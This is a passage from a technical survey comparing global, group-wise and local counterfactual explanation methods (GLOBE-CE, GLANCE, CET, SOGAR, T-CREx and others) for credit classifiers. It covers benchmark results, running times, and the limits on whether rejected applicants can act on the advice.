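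AReS can also be very slow. Ley and colleagues wrote their own version and ran it on HELOC, the home-equity data, with XGBoost, a classifier that adds up many small decision trees. After nearly 10,000 seconds, its rules covered 1.7% of the rejected applicants. Their faster variant, Fast AReS, scores only a fixed number of candidate rules and searches among the best of those. Its rules covered 28% of the rejected applicants in 94 seconds.

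### GLOBE-CE: one direction, many sizes

GLOBE-CE doesn't mine the data for rules. It finds a direction by trial and error:

1. Draw many random changes that all have the same cost. Ley and colleagues used a cost of 2, where moving a numeric feature by a tenth of its range costs 1, and so does switching a category.
2. Apply each change to every rejected person and count how many get approved.
3. Keep the change that gets the most people approved.
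4. Try that change at up to 1,000 sizes, from zero to five times the original, and record the smallest size that works for each person.

The method needs only the classifier's decisions, so it works with any classifier. A version called dGLOBE-CE adds more directions, each chosen to help as many as possible of the people the earlier directions miss.

One weakness is that the method chooses the direction by comparing candidates at a cost of 2. This can rule out a direction that would have worked for people far from approval if it were scaled up.

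Scaling is straightforward for savings but not for categories such as homeownership, which can't take fractional values. Software usually stores a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so someone in the fourth of four categories is stored as (0, 0, 0, 1). GLOBE-CE adds the scaled direction to this row and then assigns the person to the category with the largest number.

Take the direction (0, −1, 1, ½) at size k. The person in category 4 becomes (0, −k, k, 1 + k/2). They move to category 3 once k is larger than 1 + k/2, which happens when k exceeds 2. Someone in category 1 moves when k exceeds 1, and someone in category 2 when it exceeds ½. Everyone who moves ends up in category 3, because that is where the direction has its largest entry. In general, a person in category i moves when

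k > 1 / (largest entry of the direction − entry i)

Increasing the size therefore adds "if–then" rules one at a time. Ley and colleagues use this to turn a direction into a chart that people can read. Here is their chart for the German credit data, with the categories numbered:

| Feature | New rule | Coverage added | Cost for those added | Total coverage | Mean cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
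| Account status | If 2, then 4 | 33.5% | 1.00 | 33.5% | 1.00 |
| Account status | If 3, then 4 | 2.5% | 1.00 | 36.0% | 1.00 |
| Account status | If 1, then 4 | 45.2% | 1.00 | 81.2% | 1.00 |
| Telephone | If 2, then 1 | 2.5% | 1.80 | 83.7% | 1.02 |
| Employment | If not 4, then 4 | 10.2% | 1.95 | 93.9% | 1.12 |

Most of the coverage comes from account status. If the category numbers follow the order in the dataset's documentation, category 4 means having no checking account, and the telephone rule means giving up the phone registered in one's name. These rules are useful for understanding the classifier, but a bank is unlikely to want to send them to applicants as advice.

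### GLANCE: merging clusters

GLANCE returns fixed actions. It first sorts the rejected people into many small clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around their averages. It then generates several different actions that would get the average person in each cluster approved. In the main experiments, DiCE, an existing tool for local counterfactuals, produced these actions by changing randomly chosen features until the decision flipped.

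GLANCE next merges the two closest clusters, pools their actions, and repeats this until s clusters remain. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their average people plus the distance between their average actions. People with different profiles can therefore end up in the same cluster if similar changes would help them. Finally, GLANCE keeps the one action from each cluster's pool that works for the most people in that cluster. Anyone can use any of the s actions, not just the one from their own cluster.

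Priya and Quentin show why one action per average person isn't enough. Their average has 3 points of income and 3 of savings and needs only a third of a point more of each, but that change works for neither of them. Starting with small clusters makes the averages more like real people, and generating several actions for each average raises the chance that one of the actions works for other people too. But the candidates still come from a local search, so the best shared action may not be among them.

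The source of the candidates also affects the results, as the earlier comparison of GLANCE's versions showed. In a longer 2024 version of the paper, Kavouras and colleagues report that DiCE's candidates gave 99.9% coverage at a mean cost of 11.2 on HELOC with a neural network and at most four actions. A random search limited to the three most important features reduced the mean cost to 2.5, but coverage fell to 94%.

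GLANCE's last step doesn't consider cost, so it would choose an action that works for everyone at a cost of 2.3 over one that works for 98% at a cost of 1. Kavouras and colleagues defend this by arguing that cost depends on the field and that people can still pick the lowest-cost action from the final set.

### The GLANCE benchmark

Kavouras and colleagues compared GLANCE with Fast AReS, GLOBE-CE, dGLOBE-CE, CET and Group-CF. CET assigns actions through a decision tree, and Group-CF looks for a change that works for as much of a cluster as possible. They used three kinds of classifier on five datasets, four of which have already come up. The fifth, Default Credit, contains records of credit-card customers. They limited each method to at most four actions and averaged the results over five splits of the data.

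The table covers six of the 15 combinations of dataset and classifier. Each cell gives coverage in per cent, followed by mean cost.

| Data and classifier | Fast AReS | CET | Group-CF | GLOBE-CE | dGLOBE-CE | GLANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, XGBoost | 6.1 / 1.0 | No result | 96.8 / 1.4 | 82.9 / 22.8 | 93.8 / 64.8 | 99.9 / 4.9 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 55.0 / 1.2 | 63.6 / 1.0 | 100 / 4.5 | 100 / 2.8 | 100 / 8.0 | 100 / 2.3 |
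| Default Credit, XGBoost | 31.9 / 1.1 | 86.3 / 4.5 | 95.2 / 1.4 | 83.7 / 17.2 | 97.5 / 42.6 | 98.1 / 3.7 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 75.3 / 1.0 | 96.5 / 2.4 | 97.6 / 9.3 | 57.1 / 2.3 | 69.9 / 2.5 | 100 / 1.2 |
| HELOC, logistic regression | 9.2 / 1.1 | 100 / 3.6 | 90.6 / 2.4 | 99.9 / 0.7 | 99.9 / 1.6 | 100 / 1.6 |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 8.5 / 1.2 | 86.8 / 12.5 | 78.4 / 5.6 | 28.3 / 32.7 | 77.6 / 128.0 | 98.9 / 20.0 |

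Kavouras and colleagues count a comparison as a win for GLANCE when it is at least as good as the other method on both coverage and cost and better on at least one. CET did not finish on the Adult dataset, which leaves 72 comparisons. GLANCE won 41 and lost one. In the other 30, one method had better coverage and the other had a lower cost.

The count doesn't measure how large the wins were. GLANCE's only loss, to dGLOBE-CE on HELOC with a neural network, was effectively a tie. GLANCE covered 99.94% at a cost of 11.24, and dGLOBE-CE covered 99.96% at 11.07. One of GLANCE's wins, on HELOC with logistic regression, was also effectively a tie. GLANCE covered 100% at 1.55, and dGLOBE-CE covered 99.9% at 1.63.

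GLANCE beat GLOBE-CE in 13 of 15 comparisons but Fast AReS in only one, because Fast AReS helps few people and those few are close to approval. For a fairer comparison, Kavouras and colleagues also stopped GLANCE at roughly the coverage its rivals had reached, and they report that it then beat all of them. The 2024 version of their paper contains at least one exception. On HELOC with XGBoost, the restricted GLANCE covered 82% at a cost of 8.5, while Group-CF covered 78% at a cost of 5.6.

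Still, GLANCE's coverage was impressively steady. It never fell below 95%, and every other method dropped below 80% at least once.

It was much slower than GLOBE-CE, however. These are the times in seconds that Kavouras and colleagues gave in 2024 for XGBoost with at most four actions:

| Data | Fast AReS | CET | Group-CF | GLOBE-CE | dGLOBE-CE | GLANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 109 | No result after 20 hours | 597 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 134 |
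| COMPAS | 13 | 3,280 | 36 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 286 |
| Default Credit | 226 | 7,982 | 992 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 319 |
| German Credit | 55 | 347 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 67 |
| HELOC | 963 | 17,340 | 201 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 183 |

A few minutes is fast enough for a bank that updates its explanations once a month, but less convenient for a developer who wants to check a model after every round of training.

CET's original code relies on a commercial optimization program called CPLEX, which Kavouras and colleagues replaced with another, Gurobi. They report that CET failed on Adult because either the runs took more than 20 hours or Gurobi could not find a solution. They also wrote their own version of Group-CF because they found the published instructions ambiguous. The figures for both methods may therefore partly reflect these substitutions.

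### Actions or directions

The benchmark compares fixed actions, whereas GLOBE-CE varies the size of a change to ease the trade-off between coverage and cost. According to Ley and colleagues, developers can also see how coverage rises with cost along the whole direction, so they don't have to decide beforehand how to weigh one against the other.

Kavouras and colleagues object to the missing end point and the 67 separate actions on COMPAS. They also object that a direction can be inefficient even when each person stops at the right place. Priya and Quentin's best shared direction raises income and savings equally and costs each of them 1.41, while two separate actions would cost each of them 1.34.

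Much of the dispute is about how to count actions. Without a limit, GLOBE-CE produced an average of 513 actions on HELOC with logistic regression, all in the same direction and differing only in size. A bank could describe them to a regulator as one direction, but the benchmark treats each as a separate action to learn. Limiting GLOBE-CE to four sizes removes most of what Ley and colleagues added, so its results under that limit can't show whether scaling is a good idea.

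The limit of four actions also seems to have worsened GLOBE-CE's results on German Credit with logistic regression, where it should have had no effect. The unrestricted method used an average of only 1.5 actions over the five splits, and since each split needs at least one, none can have used more than three. Yet with the limit, coverage fell from 71% to 57% and the mean cost rose from 1.05 to 2.27. The restricted runs probably tried a few preset sizes instead of keeping the ones that worked best.

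Ley and colleagues note that a single direction is guaranteed to be the best possible only when the classifier's boundary is flat, as it is in logistic regression. HELOC is the only one of the five datasets without categorical features, which complicate the scaling. With logistic regression on HELOC, GLOBE-CE reached 99.9% coverage at less than half of GLANCE's cost, even when limited to four sizes. With the other two classifiers, whose boundaries can bend, its coverage on HELOC was 47% and 28%.

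### The same method at 58% and 28%

The HELOC result with XGBoost is much lower than the one in the original GLOBE-CE paper:

| Test on HELOC with XGBoost | Coverage | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ley and colleagues: one direction, cost at most 10 | 58% | 2.4 |
| Ley and colleagues: three directions, cost at most 10 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Kavouras and colleagues: one direction, any number of sizes | 30% | 2.1 |
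| Kavouras and colleagues: one direction, at most four sizes | 28% | 32.7 |
| Kavouras and colleagues: at most four directions | 78% | 128.0 |

The classifiers were probably similar. Both teams used 9,871 records and the same XGBoost settings, and their classifiers were 74% and 73% accurate on new cases.

The limit of four sizes explains the high cost but almost none of the drop in coverage, because coverage was already down to 30% without the limit. Another difference is that Ley and colleagues measured coverage on the same people they had used to find the direction, which can make a method look better than it is, but they report similar results on new people. Coverage varied by only about four or five percentage points between the five splits, so an unlucky split probably doesn't explain the drop either. The remaining possible explanation is the random search for directions, which depends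 on how many changes it draws and how many features each one may alter.

The cost of 128 is not a realistic estimate of what people would have to do. HELOC has 23 features, and moving one of them across its whole range costs 10, so the largest possible cost is 230. A cost of 128 is more than half of that, and nobody could change their finances that much. Ley and colleagues had ruled out any cost above 10 as infeasible. The cost was also identical in all five splits, which suggests that the search ran to a preset maximum.

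Fast AReS's coverage was also lower in the later test, falling from 28% to 8.5% on the same data and kind of classifier. Here the limit on the number of rules is a more plausible cause. Kavouras and colleagues allowed four rules, compared with 20 in Ley and colleagues' test, and AReS had needed 10 to 15 to reach its best accuracy in the original experiments. But doubling the limit to eight raised coverage only to 11%, so the number of rules may not be the whole explanation.

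## How group-wise explanations are computed, and what scales

A group-wise method must form the groups as well as find an explanation for each one. The four common ways of forming groups can produce four different groupings, even with only four people.

The lender approves anyone with at least 6 points of income or at least 6 of savings. This time it has rejected Ana, who has 5 points of income and 3 of savings, along with Ben (4, 5), Carl (3, 1) and Dina (1, 3). It wants to split them into two groups, each with its own direction of change, and will set the size of the change for each person.

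| What defines a group | Groups | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Similar profiles | Ana and Ben; Carl and Dina | 2.75 |
| Similar needed changes | Ana and Carl; Ben and Dina | 2 |
| A rule with one threshold | Dina (income below 2); everyone else | 2.25 |
| A chosen attribute, here sex | Ana and Dina; Ben and Carl | 2.75 |

In this example, grouping people by the change they need is as good as giving each person a separate explanation, because Ana and Carl are both closer to approval on income, and Ben and Dina on savings. But the lender has to find each person's best change before it knows the groups, and the groups may have no short description. "More income than savings" works here, though there may be nothing so simple with 23 features.

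Carl and Dina have similar profiles but need different changes, so grouping them makes one of them change more than necessary. Profile clusters also depend on how the lender scales its features, which may be unrelated to how those features affect the classifier's decision.

The threshold rule is the best one available with a single test. Its mean cost is slightly higher because Ben ends up in the income group, but applicants can look up their own group without anyone running an algorithm. A second test, "savings above 4", would separate Ben and bring the mean back to 2, but it would add a third group. Grouping by sex does poorly on cost, but an auditor comparing women with men needs those groups.

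### Trees with an action at each leaf

*Counterfactual Explanation Trees* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2022) presents CET, which appeared in the GLANCE benchmark. CET sorts people by readable rules in a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests such as "income below 2?". Everyone who reaches the same end point, or leaf, gets the same fixed action. Each person therefore gets exactly one action, whereas AReS can give some people several and others none.

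Learning the tree requires finding an action that works well for all the people at a leaf and choosing tests that divide people usefully without making the tree too big to read. CET chooses the tests with a stochastic local search, which makes random changes to them and moves toward trees with better scores. The search can miss the best tree, and it has to start again if the user wants a different balance between cost and coverage.

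*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* introduces SOGAR, a method that replaces this search with an exact one. SOGAR first lists every allowed action, each changing up to three features. It then tries every action on every rejected person and stores the cost and whether the action worked, so the tree search only looks up results.

The search relies on the fact that costs and failures add up across leaves. Suppose the first test separates Dina from the other three. For her leaf, "savings +3" and "income +5" both work, but the second costs more, so no optimal tree can contain it and the search can throw it out. For the other leaf, the useful options are:

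| Action for Ana, Ben and Carl | Total cost | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| "Income +1" | 3 | 2 |
| "Income +2" | 6 | 1 |
| "Income +3" | 9 | 0 |

None of these four options is better than another on both cost and failures, so the search keeps them all. It combines each one with every surviving option for Dina, adds up the costs and failures, and again discards any combination that is worse than another on one measure and no better on the other. Deeper trees work the same way, with smaller trees in place of the leaves. The search ends with every best compromise between cost and failures, and the user can then pick one.

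SOGAR measures cost in percentiles. If an action moves someone's income from the 40th to the 60th percentile and their savings from the 10th to the 15th, the cost is 0.20, the larger of the two shifts. When a small raise would move someone past many others, percentile shifts fit their circumstances better than a raw distance does, but the measure ignores every change except the largest.

The solution is guaranteed to be optimal only for the allowed actions, tests and tree depth. Dividing income into finer bins, for example, could allow a better action.

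On the German credit data with XGBoost, SOGAR's chosen tree had a cost of 0.09 and failed for 2% of people, compared with 0.12 and 25% for CET and 0.50 and under 1% for GLANCE. On Adult, SOGAR had a cost of 0.30 but failed for 34%, while GLANCE had a cost of 0.96 and failed for almost nobody. SOGAR had the lowest sum of cost and failure rate in every test, but the comparison favors it because the reported tree is the one with the lowest sum among all the trees it found. Each rival method produced a single result and was designed for a different aim. A bank that wants to help nearly everyone would pick a different tree, probably at a much higher cost.

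### Rules that say where to end up

*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024), by Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, also uses trees, but trains them to imitate the classifier. Its method, T-CREx, extracts rules from these simple trees. Each rule describes a region where approval is likely, such as "income at least 6". T-CREx then learns "metarules" that match groups of people to the best rule for them. For instance, applicants with an income below 2 should aim for "savings at least 6". Applicants can look up their own target in the list of metarules, which an auditor can also read in full.

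The method's weak point is that the simple tree only imitates the real classifier. If the two disagree about part of a region, some people will follow the rule and still be rejected.

How often this happens is unclear, because two evaluations gave nearly opposite results. In SOGAR's experiments with XGBoost, T-CREx failed for more than half of the people on all four datasets. Wielopolski and colleagues report that it worked for 94% of people on HELOC with a neural network, at an average distance of 0.07. That is less than half the distance Wachter's local search needed, and a shared rule shouldn't beat a search for each person's smallest change by that much. On the artificial Blobs data, they report perfect validity for T-CREx at a distance of 0.01 or less. A move that small can't bring points into the desired class when the local search had to move them 0.23. The calculation probably included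 something it shouldn't have, perhaps points already in the desired class.

### Building shared changes from individual ones

Other methods start with local explanations. Group-CF, which Warren, Delaney and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds its shared change from what the individual counterfactuals in a group have in common. Artelt and Gregoriades's algorithm also forms the groups, first clustering people by their individual counterfactuals and then searching for one low-cost change for each cluster.

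Because the second stage isn't limited to the individual changes, it could find the shared action that helped both Priya and Quentin. But it can't move anyone to another group, so it can't fix a poor clustering from the first stage. If the individual counterfactuals come from DiCE's random search, two people who need the same thing may get different suggestions and end up in different clusters.

In tests by Wielopolski and colleagues, the two-stage algorithm sorted HELOC applicants into about five groups and got all of them approved by the neural network, but the average distance was 1.90, against 1.00 for GLANCE with ten groups and 0.48 for their own method with about 17. Having fewer groups probably explains little of that gap, since the number of groups hardly affected the distance for their own method. On the handwritten digits, the two-stage algorithm ran for 16 minutes and produced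 no valid counterfactuals.

### Shared end points and mixed-integer optimisation

Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales (2024), in *Mathematical Optimization Modelling for Group Counterfactual Explanations*, treat the choice of groups and the choice of explanations as one problem. They describe four ways to allocate counterfactuals to people:

| Allocation | Who gets what |
|---|---|
| One-for-one | Each person gets their own counterfactual |
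| Many-for-one | Each person gets several alternatives |
| One-for-all | Everyone gets the same counterfactual |
| One-for-many | Each group gets one, and the method decides who is in which group |

In the last two, people share a target rather than a change, as with the earlier "income = 6", but here the target is a complete profile.

For one-for-many allocation, the problem is to

minimize Σ y_sr · ‖x_s − z_r‖²

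where x_s is person s's current profile, z_r is the target profile of group r, and y_sr is 1 if person s belongs to group r and 0 otherwise. Each person must belong to exactly one group, and the classifier must approve every target. The problem is called mixed-integer because the y's can only be 0 or 1 while the targets can take any value.

Choosing targets for group-wise explanations closely resembles an old logistics problem, in which a company decides where to build a few depots and which customers each one should serve. Here the people are the customers and the targets are the depots, and every target must lie on the approved side of the boundary. Carrizosa and colleagues therefore borrow a simple method that assigns each person to the nearest target, moves each target to the best place for its group, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

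With a straight boundary, the second step is easy. The best target is the approved profile closest to the group's average. Suppose the lender instead requires income and savings to total at least 10, and the method starts by grouping similar profiles:

1. Ana and Ben average (4.5, 4), so their target is (5.25, 4.75). Carl and Dina average (2, 2), so theirs is (5, 5).
2. Ben is now closer to the second target and Carl to the first, so they swap groups.
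3. Ana and Carl get the target (6, 4), and Ben and Dina get (4.25, 5.75). Nobody is closer to the other group's target, so the method stops.

The total squared distance falls from 44.75 to 38.75. The first grouping put similar people together, and one swap turned it into the first lender's grouping by needed change. A two-stage method would have kept the original groups. The alternating method can still get stuck, since each step improves only one half of the problem. A mixed-integer solver can prove that a solution is the best possible, though this becomes harder when the classifier is a forest of decision trees.

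The same framework can express conditions that most group methods can't. A bank could cap the size of a group, require two people to be in the same group, or penalize a rise in a feature more than a fall. It could also look for individual changes that all use the same few features. Carrizosa and colleagues tried this on ten houses from a Boston housing dataset, looking for changes that would make a logistic regression classify each house as expensive. Separate searches changed five different features across the ten houses. When the objective penalized each feature changed in any house, the solution changed only two.

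### Moving a whole distribution

A distributional counterfactual describes how an entire population would have to change for the classifier's scores to follow a desired distribution, but it doesn't necessarily give any individual advice. For example, a policymaker might ask what it would take for a region's credit scores to be distributed like the national ones.

The method uses optimal transport, which measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. When each person has a single score, it sorts the current and target scores and matches them in order. If three people score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the target scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the average squared gap is about 0.047. Two people could swap scores without changing the result, because it depends only on the overall distribution. For profiles with many features, the method projects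 everyone onto a series of lines, does the same calculation on each, and averages the results.

Gu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVER*, minimize

(1 − η) × distance between old and new profiles + η × distance between new and target scores

where η sets the balance between the two. An earlier method needed to calculate gradients through the classifier, which rules out most models built from decision trees. DISCOVER only needs the classifier's outputs. It calculates how much each person's record adds to the total, selects the k records that add most, and generates many altered versions of the population in which only those records differ. It keeps the best version, or the current one if none is better, and repeats. At the end, a statistical check decides whether the result is close enough to both the original profiles and the target scores. If it isn't, DISCOVER returns nothing.

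The limit of k applies to each round, and the selected records can differ between rounds, so the final population may contain many more than k altered records. Each record can also change in its own way. The output is therefore closer to a large set of local changes with a common goal than to a group-wise explanation, and it includes no short summary for a group to read.

### Running time

In the table of ratings, local explanations have "low" scalability, global ones "high" and group-wise ones "moderate to high". But a method can scale well in one respect and badly in another. A bank may care about how long one applicant waits, how long it takes to explain a whole population, how fast that time grows, or how much output someone has to read.

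The paper that contains the ratings also has the most useful running times. Wielopolski and colleagues ran all three levels on HELOC with logistic regression, using an Apple M1 processor with 16 GB of memory:

| Level | Fastest method | Their own method | Slowest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 8 seconds (CCHVAE) | 19 seconds | 176 seconds (DiCE) |
| Global | 0.5 seconds (GLOBE-CE) | 27 seconds | 62 seconds (GLANCE, one group) |
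| Group-wise | 0.1 seconds (T-CREx) | 170 or 230 seconds | 241 seconds (two-stage algorithm) |

CCHVAE is a local method that uses a learned model of the data to propose realistic profiles. The two group-wise figures for the paper's own method come from different tables, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ.

The choice of method matters more for speed than the level of explanation. Within the paper's own method, the local version was the fastest, which is the opposite of what the ratings suggest. The group-wise version was by far the slowest on an ordinary processor, but on a graphics processor it and the global version both took 18 seconds. With the neural network, both took about 31 seconds on the graphics processor, while on the ordinary processor the global version took 32 seconds and the group-wise version 238. A bank with suitable hardware would hardly notice the difference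 in speed between the global and group-wise versions.

These times are for whole batches. In one HELOC experiment, where people could keep separate directions, the method ended with an average of 1,022 directions, so a batch must contain at least about a thousand people. The time per person is therefore at most 0.02 seconds for the local version and about 0.17 for DiCE. At those rates, explaining five thousand rejections would take less than two minutes with the local version and about a quarter of an hour with DiCE.

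A single applicant would wait longer than 0.02 seconds, because much of the work is the same for any batch size. On the Wine dataset, the local version took nearly six seconds for only a fifth of the 178 records. A wait of a few seconds is fine for a website. The bank can also split the work among any number of computers, since each person's local explanation doesn't depend on anyone else's, and it can skip people who never ask for one.

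A new applicant can be harder to handle with a group-wise method. A tree can assign her to a group immediately, and with GLANCE the bank can try each action on her. The method of Wielopolski and colleagues learns group memberships and multipliers only for the people in the batch, so the bank would need another search to find hers. Whichever method it uses, the bank should also run the classifier on her altered profile, because an action that worked for the rest of the group may fail for her.

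### Growth with people and features

The time needed to compute local explanations grows in proportion to the number of people, and the time per person depends on the classifier. A single decision tree divides the possible profiles into boxes, so checking each approved box is enough to find the nearest approved profile. In a forest, the boxes of different trees overlap in a huge number of combinations, and finding the nearest approved profile is NP-hard.

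Group-wise methods often scale worse than local ones as the number of people grows. The method by Wielopolski and colleagues starts with as many possible directions as there are people and gives every person a score for every direction, so a thousand people need a million scores and five thousand need 25 million. The local version needs only one number per feature for each person, or 23 for HELOC.

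For SOGAR, the main difficulty is the number of actions. If ten features can change and each has ten possible changes, there are 124,600 actions with up to three changes. With twenty such features, there are about 1.16 million, more than nine times as many, and SOGAR has to try each one on every rejected person. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* warns that the stored results may not fit in memory for very large datasets. The paper gives these times with XGBoost on a fast desktop computer with a graphics card, with a limit of one hour:

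| Method | German Credit (1,000 records) | Employee Attrition (1,400) | Bank Marketing (4,500) | Adult (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-CREx | 8 s | 8 s | 7 s | 13 s |
| GLANCE | 8 s | 12 s | 11 s | 35 s |
| GLOBE-CE | 6 s | 6 s | 31 s | 205 s |
| SOGAR | 26 s | 254 s | 251 s | 763 s |
| CET | 151 s | 343 s | 439 s | Over 1 hour |
| AReS | 2,363 s | 12 s | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour |

SOGAR took ten times as long on Employee Attrition as on German Credit, although the dataset is only slightly larger, so the number of people can't be the main reason. AReS was quick on Employee Attrition, but its rules failed for 97% of people.

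In the benchmark by Kavouras and colleagues, GLOBE-CE took 5 seconds on the Adult dataset and GLANCE took 134. Later published times are 205 seconds for GLOBE-CE and 35 for GLANCE. Settings and hardware differ, but faster hardware can't explain why one method slowed down and the other sped up. Published times can show whether a method takes seconds or hours, but they are of little use for finer comparisons.

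### The amount to read

An applicant reads only one local explanation, however many people the bank rejects, but an auditor who wants to understand the classifier from local explanations may have to read five thousand, and faster computers don't reduce that number. The table's "low" rating is right in this respect.

Global and group-wise explanations can stay short as the population grows, but not all do. On HELOC with the neural network, the two-stage algorithm produced about 5 groups, the method of Wielopolski and colleagues produced 17, and T-CREx produced 27. On the handwritten digits, T-CREx produced 91. T-CREx is probably the fastest group-wise method in these tests, but it gives the reader more groups to read.

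A SOGAR tree with three levels of tests has at most eight groups, so it is easy enough to read. But on the Adult dataset, the method returns about 6,000 such trees, each with a different balance between cost and failures. Each tree takes roughly 0.2 seconds to compute, and someone then has to choose one.

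## Actionability: what an affected person can do with each kind

The published table rates actionability as "high" for local explanations, "high" for group-wise ones and "low" for global ones. A local explanation starts from one applicant's own profile, so it seems natural that she could do more with it. But the argument for this rests on four premises:

1. She can change the features that the explanation mentions.
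2. The cost that the search minimizes matches the effort she would have to make.
3. Her actions will change her profile in the way the search assumes, and in no other way.
4. The bank will still approve the new profile when she applies again.

### Features that people can't change

Most methods let the user hold features such as age and race fixed. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) also checks whether changing the other features could get a person approved. Its method works for linear classifiers, which give points for each feature and approve anyone whose total reaches a cutoff. The method starts from a list of the changes a person could make to each feature, including one-way changes such as gaining a PhD. A solver then either finds the lowest-cost combination that leads to approval or proves that none exists, usually in under a tenth of a second.

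Suppose a lender requires 10 points and an applicant has 4. If she can gain at most 3 points from income and 2 from savings, her score can't exceed 9, so she has no recourse.

A proof that no counterfactual exists is more informative than a failed search. If DiCE finds no counterfactual after trying random changes, one may still exist. Likewise, if a bank's shared actions work for 95% of rejected applicants, the other 5% may have options that the bank didn't include.

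Ustun and colleagues audited classifiers trained on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers. The classifiers differed in how strongly training favoured using fewer features. This setting had little effect on accuracy, but at high values it left some people with no recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had *ever* defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. Ustun and colleagues suggest recording only recent defaults instead.

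The proof is only as reliable as the list of allowed changes. In another experiment, Ustun and colleagues let every feature change except age and number of dependents. Their suggestions for a typical 28-year-old then included raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one.

Some features also change together. In an example from *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023), someone who gains two more years of account history also becomes two years older. A check that holds age fixed would test a profile that person can never have.

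### Effort differs from person to person

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the usual cost measures depend on the lender's data, not on the applicant's life. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different advice. Neither figure shows whether she could find a better-paid job tomorrow or would need six months of hard work to earn a raise.

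The advice can also conflict with her other goals. If a lender tells her to stay in her job longer, she might have to turn down a new one with better health insurance. A lender could avoid this by learning about her health, family and plans, but Barocas and colleagues point out that this would invade her privacy to respect her autonomy.

A less intrusive option is to ask her a few questions. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, propose asking applicants which features they can't change and how they would rank the rest by difficulty. They tested the idea on simulated loan applicants, who could each change only a random selection of income, savings, loan amount and loan duration.

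| Features each person can change | Exact search: approved | Fast method: approved | Fast method: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

The exact search rejects any new profile that is less common in the data than the person's current one, while the fast method, which uses neural networks, only tries to avoid such profiles. A less common profile may still be attainable, so the 22% probably understates how many people have a realistic option. But the fast method's high approval rates are too optimistic if many of its suggested profiles are unrealistic.

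Ranking features restricts the search less than ruling them out. When people ranked all four features and ruled none out, the exact search still succeeded for 96% of them. Between 39% and 49% received advice to change the feature they had ranked hardest, compared with 61% when the search ignored the rankings. That advice is useless to anyone who ranked a feature hardest because they cannot change it at all.

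*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) extends the argument about personal cost to people who want to challenge a decision. They may have different grounds for complaint and different evidence, so a counterfactual that helps one may not help another.

### Changes with side effects

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

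But suppose people save 30% of their salary. A $10,000 raise then adds $3,000 to her balance and increases her total by 10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = $25,000. The salary counterfactual therefore specifies a raise 2.5 times as large as she needs.

Side effects can also work against the applicant, as when a job change resets her length of employment. Suppose a lender adds income in thousands to twice the number of years in the current job, and requires 60 points:

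| What the applicant does | Income | Years in job | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 5 | 55 |
| Earns more, as the counterfactual assumes | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| Earns more by changing jobs | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Waits a year and gets a small raise | 48 | 6 | 60 |

As Barocas and colleagues point out, if the explanation mentions only income, a loan applicant may not know that the lender also considers length of employment. She could follow the explanation exactly and end up further from approval than when she started.

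Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if none of the changed features affects any others. They therefore propose causal recourse, a search for the action that takes the least effort once its effects on other features are included. This requires equations for how the features affect one another. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) shows that no method can guarantee recourse without the true equations. One alternative it proposes uses an action's average effect on similar people, so even advice for one person may depend on how well she matches a group.

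### Advice that expires

An applicant's circumstances may change while they raise their savings or finish a degree. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) simulated this by adding trends to three datasets while keeping the classifier fixed. In the loan data, income followed a trend, and people could change their income and savings. The table shows how often the advice worked at different steps of the simulation. The first three methods include a fixed safety margin.

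| How the method chooses the advice | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 91% | 54% | 17% |
| Estimates side effects for the individual | 92% | 65% | 24% |
| Uses average side effects for similar people | 78% | 60% | 39% |
| Also forecasts the trend | 82% | 89% | 72% |

The forecasting method was much better on average at step 100, but its success rate had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points over ten runs. On the Adult data, by contrast, none of these methods lost more than six points between steps 50 and 100. How quickly advice stops working depends on the trend.

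De Toni and colleagues prove that if the future contains any randomness, nobody can work out the best individual action for a future date. On the loan data, averages for similar people held up better than individual estimates. This isn't evidence for group-wise explanations, because each person in the experiment still received separate advice.

The advice can also change the classifier. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes features that make someone qualified from features that are only signs of it. A master's degree can make someone a better software engineer, while frequent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is mostly a sign that they already are one. If rejected applicants use a tool to fake the activity, it stops predicting skill, and the employer's classifier, once retrained, will stop rewarding it.

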